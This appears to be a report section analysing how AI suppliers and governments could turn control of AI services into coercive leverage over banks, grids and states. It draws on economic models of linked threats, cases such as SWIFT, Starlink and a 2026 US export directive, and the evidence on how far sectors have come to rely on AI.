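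A hegemon has reason to demand changes in behaviour from targets whose choices affect many others, and money from the rest. An AI supplier might similarly press a few large banks to adopt its data format, expecting smaller banks to follow because they need to exchange payments with the large ones.

An imaginary planner who cares about the welfare of every country would join all the same threats as the hegemon, because they make more trade possible, but would never demand payments. Payments add to what the target owes and so make cheating more tempting, which reduces trade. The hegemon demands them anyway because its own country receives the money. Some firms and countries can end up worse off than they would be without a hegemon, if its demands harm them more than the extra enforcement helps.

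The supplement shows that when two hegemons can offer exactly the same joint threats, they bid each other's demands down to zero and the target keeps the whole gain. When their threats do not overlap, competition does little to limit what either can demand. This suggests that a government would be better protected if two AI companies could each run both the grid and the payments network than if one ran the grid and the other ran the payments network.

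### Plain threats to cut off a target

In the grid example, the company tells the government to agree or lose the services. This threat is blunter than any in the main model of Clayton and colleagues, who treat such threats as an extension. It worsens the target's disagreement point, which is what the target gets by refusing, whereas the joint threat in the main model improves what the target gets by agreeing.

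They argue that plain threats are partly self-defeating when the hegemon repeats them. Suppose the hegemon supplies a service worth 12 a year to a government with a discount factor of 0.9. Losing the service for good would cost the government 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 in today's terms, so it would pay almost 120 to satisfy a demand it knew was the last. But if it expects the hegemon to take the full 12 every year from now on, keeping the service brings it no future benefit, and it will pay at most 12 this year.

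Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, give general readers a simpler reason for the strength of joint threats. A country that controls many inputs can inflict greater losses. That explains why it has more power than a country that controls one, but not why joining the threats should help, since two separate threats could inflict the same total losses.

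### The grid and the payments network

The following example uses illustrative figures for two sectors, grid scheduling (sector 1) and payment screening (sector 2). The withdrawal cost, L, is what the government loses if a service stops. Suppose L(1) = 10, L(2) = 2, and the loss of both services, L(1,2), is 12. The demand in the grid sector is a long exclusive contract, which would cost the government 3. The demand in payments is access to transaction records, which would cost it 6.

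If a different supplier holds each position and threatens to withdraw only its own service, the government can refuse either demand or both.

| The government refuses | Cost it avoids | Loss it suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Grid demand only | 3 | 10 |
| Payments demand only | 6 | 2 |
| Both demands | 9 | 12 |

Refusing leaves it better off only in payments, so it grants the exclusive contract but keeps its transaction records private and does without the screening service.

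A supplier that holds both positions can threaten to withdraw both services if the government refuses either demand. The government would then lose 12 whether it refused one demand or both, so it has no reason to refuse only one. The separate limits on what each threat can support disappear, just as the conditions on cheating a single supplier disappeared under a joint trigger. Meeting both demands loses the government 9, which is less than 12, so it gives in to both. The grid threat exceeds the grid demand by 7. Together with the 2 from the payments threat, this covers the payments demand of 6 and leaves 3 unused.

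A supplier that works in both sectors gets this result only by linking its threats. If it made them separately, the government would refuse the payments demand as before.

The result also depends on the grid demand being modest. If meeting it cost the government 10, the grid threat would have no force left over to support the payments demand. The two demands together would cost 16, and the government would rather lose both services. The supplier could still win concessions worth 10 over the grid and up to 2 over payments, but separate threats would have won the same. The example illustrates Wagner's point about unequal dependence.

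### A target that decides for both sectors

The example assumes that one government bears both losses and can grant both demands. Suppose instead that a private grid operator and a group of private banks each act for themselves. The operator stands to lose 10 but cannot open the banks' records. The banks can open them, but would rather lose 2 than give up 6. The joint threat then fails unless the operator pays the banks at least 4 to give in. The operator could afford to, since it would still lose less than 10, but the two would have to agree on the payment while the supplier waited.

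In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study this problem with plain threats. A hegemon sells an input to a small country with two sectors. One sector cannot produce without the input, while the other can also use a rival's technology, which the hegemon wants it to abandon.

When the hegemon threatens firms, it faces a separate limit in each sector. It can take the dependent sector's profits as payment, but those firms cannot change what the other sector buys. The hegemon may therefore have more power than it can put to good use in one sector and too little in the other. When it threatens the government with losing the input everywhere, it faces a single limit:

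total cost of the demands ≤ profits that both sectors earn from the hegemon's input.

It can then take less money from the dependent sector and have the government restrict the rival technology in the other. The paper calls this slack sharing. Slack sharing works because a government can tax and regulate its own firms, whereas a foreign hegemon must persuade or threaten them.

Threatening the government has a disadvantage for the hegemon if the rival technology becomes more productive as more firms use it. A single firm gains little by resisting, because it is left with a technology that everyone else has dropped. A government has more reason to resist, because it can keep the technology in wide use. The hegemon does better by threatening firms when this effect is strong, when the dependent sector offers little slack to share, or when the hegemon already has plenty of power over the other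 sector. It does better by threatening the government when it cares a great deal about suppressing the rival technology.

In this analysis, the government has complete control over its firms. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that real governments face legal and political limits, and they expect weaker control to make firms more attractive targets than the government. In the AI example, a finance minister who cannot give orders to an independent central bank may be unable to meet a demand about payments, however much the country stands to lose from a blackout.

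The authors suggest that the same trade-off applies to groups of countries, such as the European Union. A bloc that negotiates as one can consider effects that a single member would ignore. But it also combines its members' losses, so a hegemon could use one member's dependence to win a concession from another. Countries that bargained jointly with an AI supplier might face the same problem.

### When joint threats raise the total

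With L(1,2) = 12, joining the threats does not increase how much the government would concede in total. Separate suppliers could extract up to 10 over the grid and 2 over payments, and a single supplier making a joint threat could also extract up to 12. The single supplier can divide the 12 between the sectors however it likes, so linkage only moves power from one sector to the other.

The total can change if losing one service affects how much the other matters. For example, L(1) can stay at 10 and L(2) at 2 while the harm from losing both services varies.

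| L(1,2) | Most that separate holders can get in total | Most that one holder can get with a joint threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 18 | 12 | 18 |

Suppose each AI system could take over some of the other's work in an emergency. Losing one is then bearable, but losing both also removes the fallback, so L(1,2) might be 18. Separate suppliers still cannot get more than 10 and 2, because the government can refuse one of them and rely on the other. A single supplier of both systems can get 18, so joining the threats adds 6 to the 12 that separate suppliers could get in total.

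Losses can also overlap. If the grid fails and the banks lose power, they have no transfers to screen, so losing the screening system as well adds no further loss, and L(1,2) is 10. A single supplier can still win the original demands, since 9 is less than 10. But it cannot extract more in total than separate suppliers could. Separate suppliers who each demanded their maximum would fail, because the government would rather lose 10 than give up 12.

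In general, separate holders can get at most L(1) + L(2) or L(1,2), whichever is smaller, while a joint threat can get up to L(1,2). Joint threats therefore raise the total only when

L(1,2) > L(1) + L(2).

Clayton and colleagues describe such a case in energy. A hegemon that controls one variety of natural gas has little power because buyers can switch to another. If it can withhold every variety at once, the threat becomes very valuable.

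Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give a formula for such losses. If a hegemon cuts off goods that make up a share Ω of a country's spending, the country loses

β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)),

where σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily it can substitute one good for another, and β measures how well its production scales up. Cutting off 40 per cent of spending gives a logarithm of about 0.51, while cutting off 80 per cent gives about 1.61. Losing two suppliers with 40 per cent each therefore costs more than three times as much as losing one. The same curve explains why even a small alternative supplier can greatly weaken a threat.

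That formula fits two AI systems that do similar work better than it fits grid scheduling and payment screening, which cannot easily replace each other. The opposite happens with inputs that a firm must use together. The supplement to the 2026 framework shows that when inputs are complementary enough, losing one stops the firm from using the rest, so losing the others does no further harm.

Two services can also reinforce each other without being substitutes. Spagnolo (1999), in *On Interdependent Supergames*, studied firms that meet in several markets without assuming that every pound of profit is worth the same to them. His doctoral thesis, *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (1999), gives taxes, imperfect financial markets and managers who prefer steady profits as reasons why an extra pound is worth less in a good year than in a bad one. Under that condition,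 contact across markets always makes it easier to keep prices high, even if the markets are identical. It can also let firms sustain high prices in a set of markets when they could not do so in any one alone.

Suppose a firm earns 1 in each of two identical markets, and its managers value total profit at its square root. Losing one market lowers that value from about 1.41 to 1, a loss of 0.41. Losing both leaves the firm with no profit and lowers the value to zero, a loss of 1.41, more than three times as large.

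Spagnolo extended the result to other repeated dealings, such as informal contracts. Linking them always helps the parties cooperate if gains in one make gains in another worth less. The harm from withdrawing two services could follow the same pattern if they share a backup. For example, a government might employ one team of engineers who can either schedule power stations by hand or review suspicious transfers. The team could cover for the loss of either AI system, but not both at once. A supplier that controlled both could exploit this even though the systems do entirely different work.

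## How control of a network hub becomes coercive power

Joint threats work only against a target that cannot easily replace the services at stake. Targets are often in that position because a whole industry relies on the same few intermediaries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how this happens and how governments exploit it. Their evidence comes from bank messaging and the internet, so applying their explanation to AI is an inference. Two recent disputes, over satellite internet in Ukraine and over access to an American company's AI models, offer more direct evidence.

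### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Its hubs are the nodes with far more ties than most. Suppose a new bank can join one of two messaging services that cost the same. One reaches 600 of the banks the new bank deals with, and the other reaches 400. The new bank will join the larger service, which makes that service more attractive to the next bank. The larger service also handles more traffic, so its operator learns more about what users need and can spread its costs over more messages.

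A network can become concentrated around a few hubs without anyone planning it, and the concentration is hard to reverse. A bank that leaves the dominant service gains little unless the banks it deals with leave too. Farrell and Newman argue that the main global networks have become more centralised, with many of their hubs in the United States, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected such imbalances to shrink as new hubs appeared.

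A hub gives its controller a kind of power that Hirschman's account of trade does not cover. A country that controls a hub can interrupt dealings between two foreigners who buy nothing from it, while a country that sells goods can withhold only those goods, and the buyer may find another seller. Some markets, such as oil, have no such point of control because there are many sellers and buyers can usually switch between them.

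### Two effects and two conditions

The panopticon effect means that whoever has access to a hub can learn who is dealing with whom, which helps them negotiate and find an opponent's weak points. Farrell and Newman named it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. The chokepoint effect includes cutting others off from the hub and penalising them for using it.

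To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. The state also needs institutions that can turn this authority into orders, such as a law that compels a company to hand over records and an agency that can enforce it. A state may have the institutions for one effect but not the other.

By inference, similar conditions apply to a company that supplies an AI system. Owning the system gives the company authority, but it also needs the technical means to read customers' data or stop their service, and contracts and laws that allow it to do so. A supplier that installs a model on a bank's own computers may be unable to do either.

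### SWIFT and the internet

SWIFT is the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it as a cooperative in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels, because they feared having to rely on a rival, a large New York bank that was promoting its own messaging system. By 2016, SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

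Governments noticed the value of those records well before they used them. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data to trace terrorist financing.

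The chokepoint effect followed in 2012. A US Senate committee approved a measure that would have let the government penalise SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then prohibited SWIFT from serving the banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement included it.

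Disconnecting Iran from SWIFT was issue linkage, because Iran lost access to payments and could regain it by making concessions on nuclear technology. Campaigners for the ban argued that the link was substantive because Iran used SWIFT to finance its nuclear programme. We cannot tell from this case how much the disconnection contributed to the nuclear agreement, since Iran faced many other sanctions at the same time.

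Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have struggled to get Iranian institutions cut off from SWIFT on its own in 2012 if the European Union had firmly opposed it. In 2018, after Washington left the nuclear agreement, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, despite European objections. SWIFT said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A government may therefore be able to use a hub outside its borders if it can hurt the organisation that runs the hub.

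The internet has hubs too. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in northern Virginia. American intelligence agencies made full use of the panopticon effect, in what Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us". They compelled technology companies to hand over foreigners' records and copied data from the cables and exchanges it passed through.

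The United States did not use the internet as a chokepoint in the same way. It had committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control, so it had few legal tools for making technology companies cut other countries off. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. The comparison supports the claim that controlling a hub is not enough for coercion, but it can't show whether the lack of legal tools or the lack of will mattered more, because both were present. A government that changed its mind about openness might find or create the legal tools it lacked.

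### What a holder in several sectors could learn

Each effect can make the other more useful. The historian Harold James, whom Farrell and Newman quote, observed that Britain was once the hub of trade, finance and insurance. This gave its military planners a unique view of where strategic goods went and how someone might interrupt them. Insurance and banking records could show them where a blockade would do damage.

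An AI supplier that works in two sectors could presumably do something similar. Suppose it schedules a country's power stations and screens its bank transfers. If the scheduling stopped, the government would lose 10 without a backup but only 4 with one. The supplier considers the two cases equally likely. It could demand a concession worth 4, which the government would accept in either case. Or it could demand 10, which the government would accept only if it had no backup, for an average gain of 5. If the government refused, the supplier would have to stop the service or back down.

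Now suppose the supplier can tell from the bank transfers it screens whether the grid operator still pays the firm that maintains its backup. The supplier can then demand 10 if the payments have stopped and 4 if they continue, so it gains 7 on average and never has to carry out a threat. The payment data strengthens its threat over the grid, even though it has not threatened to stop screening transfers.

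No one has documented an AI supplier doing this. The supplier would need to keep the records, combine them with permission or in breach of the rules, and recognise what they meant. Suppliers do keep some customer data for other purposes. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy creates difficulties with customers, which suggests that some of them object to being watched. A target that distrusts its supplier can keep its most revealing work elsewhere, but only if it knows which work that is.

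### The hubs of the AI supply chain

AI services depend on several layers of suppliers. Developers train models on specialised chips, usually in data centres that cloud companies own, and most customers then reach the models over the internet. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers using the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

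index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, a market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American competition authorities treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | 19% (largest provider) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
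| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu compiled these figures in July 2026, although most of the market shares are for 2025. They also include an estimate that a single firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run models. Further up the supply chain, China dominates the refining of several minerals and has restricted exports of some.

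The narrowest hubs are therefore in chipmaking, upstream of the services that a bank or grid operator uses. The model figure needs particular care because it comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. It is weak evidence of which supplier a given bank relies on or how long that bank would need to switch, because a customer can depend heavily on one supplier even when the market has a dozen.

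Concentration also does not measure how much a target would lose if it were cut off. Akimitsu shows that a higher price for an input hardly matters when the input makes up a small share of a product's cost. If a metal accounts for 0.5 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price adds about 0.5 per cent to that cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get the metal at all cannot make the chip, so the threat lies in withholding the metal.

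Cutting off access also causes harm faster at some layers than at others. A country that can no longer buy chips may be able to run those it has installed for years, whereas it would immediately lose the use of a model hosted on a foreign company's servers. In Keohane and Nye's terms, a threat over chips relies more on vulnerability, while a threat over a hosted model can exploit sensitivity, even if rival models could eventually replace it.

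The model layer looks very different when counted by country. When Akimitsu grouped frontier models by the nationality of their developers, the index was roughly 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample, and American ones released 68. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

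The US government can hold more leverage than any single American AI company. A foreign bank that loses one company's model can switch to another American model, unless the government orders all the companies to withdraw. The government's position resembles that of the hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' energy example, which gains power by withholding every variety of gas at once. Models with open weights, which customers can download and run on their own machines, limit this power. Chinese models of this kind accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

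Some companies operate at several layers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that the same firm can rent out computing power, develop models, invest in other developers and compete with its own customers. Such a cloud company could withhold processors from a developer to win a concession on something else, such as access to the developer's models. This too is an inference from the structure of the market.

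### Starlink and Ukraine's minerals

In February 2025, American negotiators reportedly threatened to cut Ukraine off from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine had come to rely on this privately owned service, though it is not an AI system. Musk had rushed thousands of terminals to the country after Russia's 2022 invasion destroyed other communications, and the Ukrainian military used Starlink to operate drones.

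President Donald Trump's administration wanted $500 billion of Ukraine's mineral wealth as repayment for wartime aid. A detailed proposal would have given Washington and American firms half of the country's critical minerals, including its lithium and titanium. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, the United States also wanted revenue from oil, gas and ports. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy refused, objecting that Washington had offered no specific security guarantees.

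*US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, a Reuters report by Shalal and Roulette, cites three people familiar with the matter as saying that American negotiators raised Ukraine's access to Starlink after Zelenskyy turned down the first minerals proposal. One of them, who had been briefed on the talks, said the issue came up again on 20 February, when Zelenskyy met the American envoy Keith Kellogg. According to this source, the Ukrainians were told at the meeting that they faced an imminent shutoff unless they reached a deal.

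Musk called the report false and accused Reuters of lying, but offered no evidence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. The White House, the Defense Department, SpaceX and the Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The threat is therefore reported only by unnamed sources and disputed only by Musk, who owns the service but may not have known what the negotiators had said.

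It is also unclear whether the negotiators could have carried out the threat. According to UNN's *Musk calls Reuters' information about US threats to cut off Starlink*, Poland's digital minister said his country had a commercial agreement to pay for Ukraine's Starlink service, so a shutoff would also have harmed an American ally. But Musk had curtailed Ukraine's access at least once before, in autumn 2022, so the Ukrainians had reason to take the threat seriously.

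The United States and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April 2025. It created a joint investment fund and did not require Ukraine to repay past aid, so Washington got much less than it had first demanded. Starlink kept working. We cannot tell from the outcome whether the reported threat had any effect, because the United States also briefly suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in March, and Ukraine had its own reasons for wanting American investment.

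If the report is accurate, this was tactical linkage in Haas's sense, since the satellite service had nothing to do with who owned the lithium deposits. It was also a plain threat that would lower the target's disagreement point. The holder was a government, which might have been able to direct the company that owned the service.

The case also shows that a holder can seek a concession in a sector where it supplies nothing. Washington did not run Ukraine's mines. In principle, a company that only scheduled a country's power stations could likewise demand access to the country's bank records. Working in a second sector would give the company more services to withdraw and better information about where withdrawal would do harm, but it could attempt linkage without these advantages.

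### The June 2026 export directive

The US government openly used its authority over an AI company in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of its most advanced model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

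The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could do the same in the company's later tests.

Accounts of the demand come mainly from the government's side. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions requests that the company pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious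 enough to justify a recall. Neither Rozenshtein nor Bove establishes that officials threatened export controls in advance. Once the controls were in force, however, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped to lift them after Anthropic had dealt with the safety issue (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick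 added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments.

The government got concessions after closing a chokepoint, but how large they were is harder to judge. Anthropic had already worked with federal agencies on testing for nearly two years, and it described some of its commitments as a continuation of that work.

All of these demands concerned the safety and security of the models. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the government. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and connected it with that dispute, and Rozenshtein notes that some might see the order as further punishment. But punishing a company over an earlier dispute is different from offering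 to restore its models if it gives way, and no public evidence shows that officials made such an offer. On the available record, the directive is an example of the chokepoint effect without issue linkage.

Washington also did not publicly demand anything from the foreign governments whose citizens lost access, but those governments could see how it might. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. To turn the order into linkage against France, Washington would have to make French access depend on something else, such as a change in trade policy. That it could do so remains an inference from the power it demonstrated.

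The directive also bears on Farrell and Newman's second condition. In 2019 they found that the United States lacked the institutions to use technology companies as chokepoints. Seven years later, the Commerce Department adapted a tool it had used to stop exports of advanced chips to China. The legal basis for doing so was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that sending questions to a model does not reveal its underlying technology. One customer sued on 23 June. Anthropic nevertheless complied with the directive within hours, so the government was able to stop the service even though its authority was contested.

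At first, the order cut off American users as well as foreign users. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack. A threat is harder to carry out when it does this much harm to the holder's own country. But the partial release on 26 June restored Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies while others still had to wait. Within two weeks, the government and Anthropic had found a way to choose who could use the model.

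## How several sectors come to rely on one AI system

Cutting a customer off from an AI model does little harm if the customer can have another one working the next day, so leverage depends on how much the customer relies on the model. The number of users is a poor measure of this reliance. An office where everyone uses a chatbot might lose an afternoon switching to a rival, while a power company that uses AI for a single task in its control room might be unable to operate without it.

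### From use to reliance

Reliance on an AI system usually develops gradually. A grid operator might first adopt a system that suggests when each power station should run, while its engineers still write the schedule. Later, the operator lets the system send the schedule straight to the power stations. The engineers retire or change jobs, and nobody trains successors. Meanwhile, the operator builds its data, software and procedures around the system, which makes replacing it slower and more expensive.

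A rough formula shows how each step raises the withdrawal cost:

L(1) = (h − f) × T + s

Here h is the harm a day without the service would cause if the operator had no fallback, and f is the part of that harm the fallback prevents. T is the number of days the operator needs to install a replacement, and s is the one-off cost of installing it. The figures below are illustrative and end at the withdrawal cost of 10 used in the earlier example of the grid and the payments network.

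| Stage | h | f | T | s | L(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integration | 0.50 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss of skills | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harder switching | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |

When the engineers leave, the withdrawal cost rises from 2 to 5 even though the AI system does no more work than before. Adoption figures would not show this increase. If the operator could instead install a replacement in one day at a cost of 0.5, the withdrawal cost would be less than 1 at every stage in the table.

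In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a similar progression in American infrastructure. They report that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in during a failure or to reverse course later. They also warn that fixing problems could become prohibitively expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. As a precedent, they cite utilities that began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and are still struggling with the resulting cyberattacks.

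The loss of human skills through reliance on AI is still largely a forecast, but a similar loss has happened in military procurement. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, describe how the US government increasingly outsourced the development of military technology from the late 1970s and gave up much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. After the Cold War, its suppliers merged into a handful of dominant firms, and the competition that was meant to keep costs down dwindled.

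### Evidence from six sectors

The energy sector shows some of the clearest signs of integration. Utilities use AI to balance supply and demand and to spot unusual behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that AI in power grids and factories is moving from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output directly changes what machines do. Some operators of solar, wind and battery farms are exploring AI agents. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in warning about this shift. He does not say how many operators have taken this step.

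In transport, HSToday describes AI systems that coordinate traffic and predict disruptions. Losing a prediction is usually less serious than losing control of a machine, because staff can still run the service, though with less warning of trouble. Pendleton and colleagues make a similar comparison between sectors. A failed AI model at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cause a power outage.

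Finance has better data on suppliers than the other sectors because its regulators have begun to name the most important ones. In July 2026 the United Kingdom brought four cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) under direct oversight as critical suppliers to the financial sector. The European Union had designated 19 technology companies the year before. These lists identify suppliers whose failure could hurt many firms at once, but they mostly cover general computing and don't show how much of it supports AI.

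A power failure at one of Google's London data centres in October 2026 gave some idea of how critical these services are. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reported that the digital bank Revolut listed card payments and cash withdrawals, which are core to its business, among the services affected. Royal Mail also used services that the outage disrupted and was aware of problems, but its letters and parcels still arrived.

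The evidence that the health sector relies on AI is weaker. Pendleton and colleagues list better diagnosis among the benefits of AI, but this does not show that hospitals would struggle without it. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the London outage also affected hospitals, but that is evidence of reliance on cloud computing, not AI. A hospital that cannot work without its patient records may still manage well without its AI diagnostic tools.

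Governments are adopting AI quickly. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found that US federal contracts for AI have grown significantly. Spending does not show what happens when a system stops, but American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that agencies are rapidly embedding AI systems that carry out tasks without human oversight or provide the main basis for federal decisions. An agency that uses AI this way may have no other source of judgment to rely on.

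The American military uses AI in recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and target selection, and relies on a small group of companies to supply it. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks. Much of its targeting runs through the Maven Smart System, a command platform that contains language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Public money paid for the platform's development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

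### The same supplier underneath

Sectors can rely on one supplier without buying the same product. Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from one firm and a hospital buys appointment software from another. If both firms send their data to the same AI model, whoever controls that model can disrupt both the bank and the hospital. Two products that use different models may still run in the same company's data centres. The bank and the hospital might not know that they share a supplier, because their contracts are with the software firms.

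A failure at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic, showed how hard such a connection can be to notice. In February 2026, a faulty clean-up program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses belonging to Cloudflare's customers, causing a six-hour disruption. Haranas cites an analysis by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes, which found the failure hard to diagnose because customers and service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source.

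Market concentration gives a rough idea of how often sectors will share a supplier. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, divided by 10,000, equals the chance that two purchases picked at random went to the same supplier. Akimitsu's figure for cloud computing was 1,410, which gives a chance of about 14 per cent. Six sectors make 15 possible pairs. If each sector chose one main cloud supplier independently, in line with market shares, about two of the 15 pairs would share one:

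15 × 0.141 ≈ 2.1

For advanced chip packaging, with an index of 8,100, the figure would be about 12 pairs. Real sectors spread their purchases over several suppliers, so more pairs probably overlap, but each overlap matters less. Still, the calculation shows that some sharing is likely even in a market that US competition authorities would not call highly concentrated.

A supplier that serves several sectors does not automatically have usable leverage over them. To pressure one country's banks and hospitals, a cloud company would have to identify the computers doing their work and stop only those. A model developer might find this kind of targeting easier if each customer had its own account, and harder if software firms mixed many customers' requests. Nobody has documented a supplier using a shared service to apply pressure in this way.

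AI also depends on some of the sectors it serves. Pendleton and colleagues point out that data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the operators of those networks increasingly need AI. The London outage began with a fault in an underground power cable and ended with people unable to pay by card. Because of such links, the losses from withdrawing AI from two sectors can overlap, as in the earlier example of a blackout that leaves the banks with no transfers to screen.

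The advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that weaknesses in AI systems cross company and sector boundaries, so no company can defend against them on its own. It wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure in its own right. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, writes that nobody yet has a good understanding of how far a failure in digital infrastructure could spread, and recommends mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on.

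### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, email and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that handle traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. Planned maintenance had left fewer servers available. Microsoft had also moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and messaging product, onto the same servers, so two products that look separate to customers shared a point of failure. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, the servers stopped responding.

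Within an hour, a Microsoft outage led to reports of problems from 74 countries and territories (ABC News, *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*, 2026). Governments, courts, health services, airlines and banks all had trouble. A judge in Manchester stopped a trial and sent the jury home. *Microsoft Outage hits global operations* (Bickerton, 2026) describes how New Zealand's immigration service paused all visa processing and the South African airline CemAir reported disruptions. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the customers affected. Microsoft announced on 14 November that it had restored every service.

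Some customers had fallbacks. British police could not receive crime reports online, so they asked people to phone in urgent ones. A jail in Colorado stopped getting the emails it needed to process online bond payments, so people had to pay bonds in person. These arrangements were slower, but they worked because staff could still answer a phone or take a payment. Such fallbacks are harder to arrange for a task that only the AI system can do.

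Several other organisations had failures in the same week as the Microsoft outage, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and most of the companies involved found no evidence that the failures were linked. The Microsoft outage alone still shows that courts, airlines and immigration offices can rely on the same supplier.

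The outage was also an accident rather than a threat. Nobody demanded anything, and no customer could have ended it by making a concession. Microsoft had every reason to restore the service quickly. AI did not cause the outage, though Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed.

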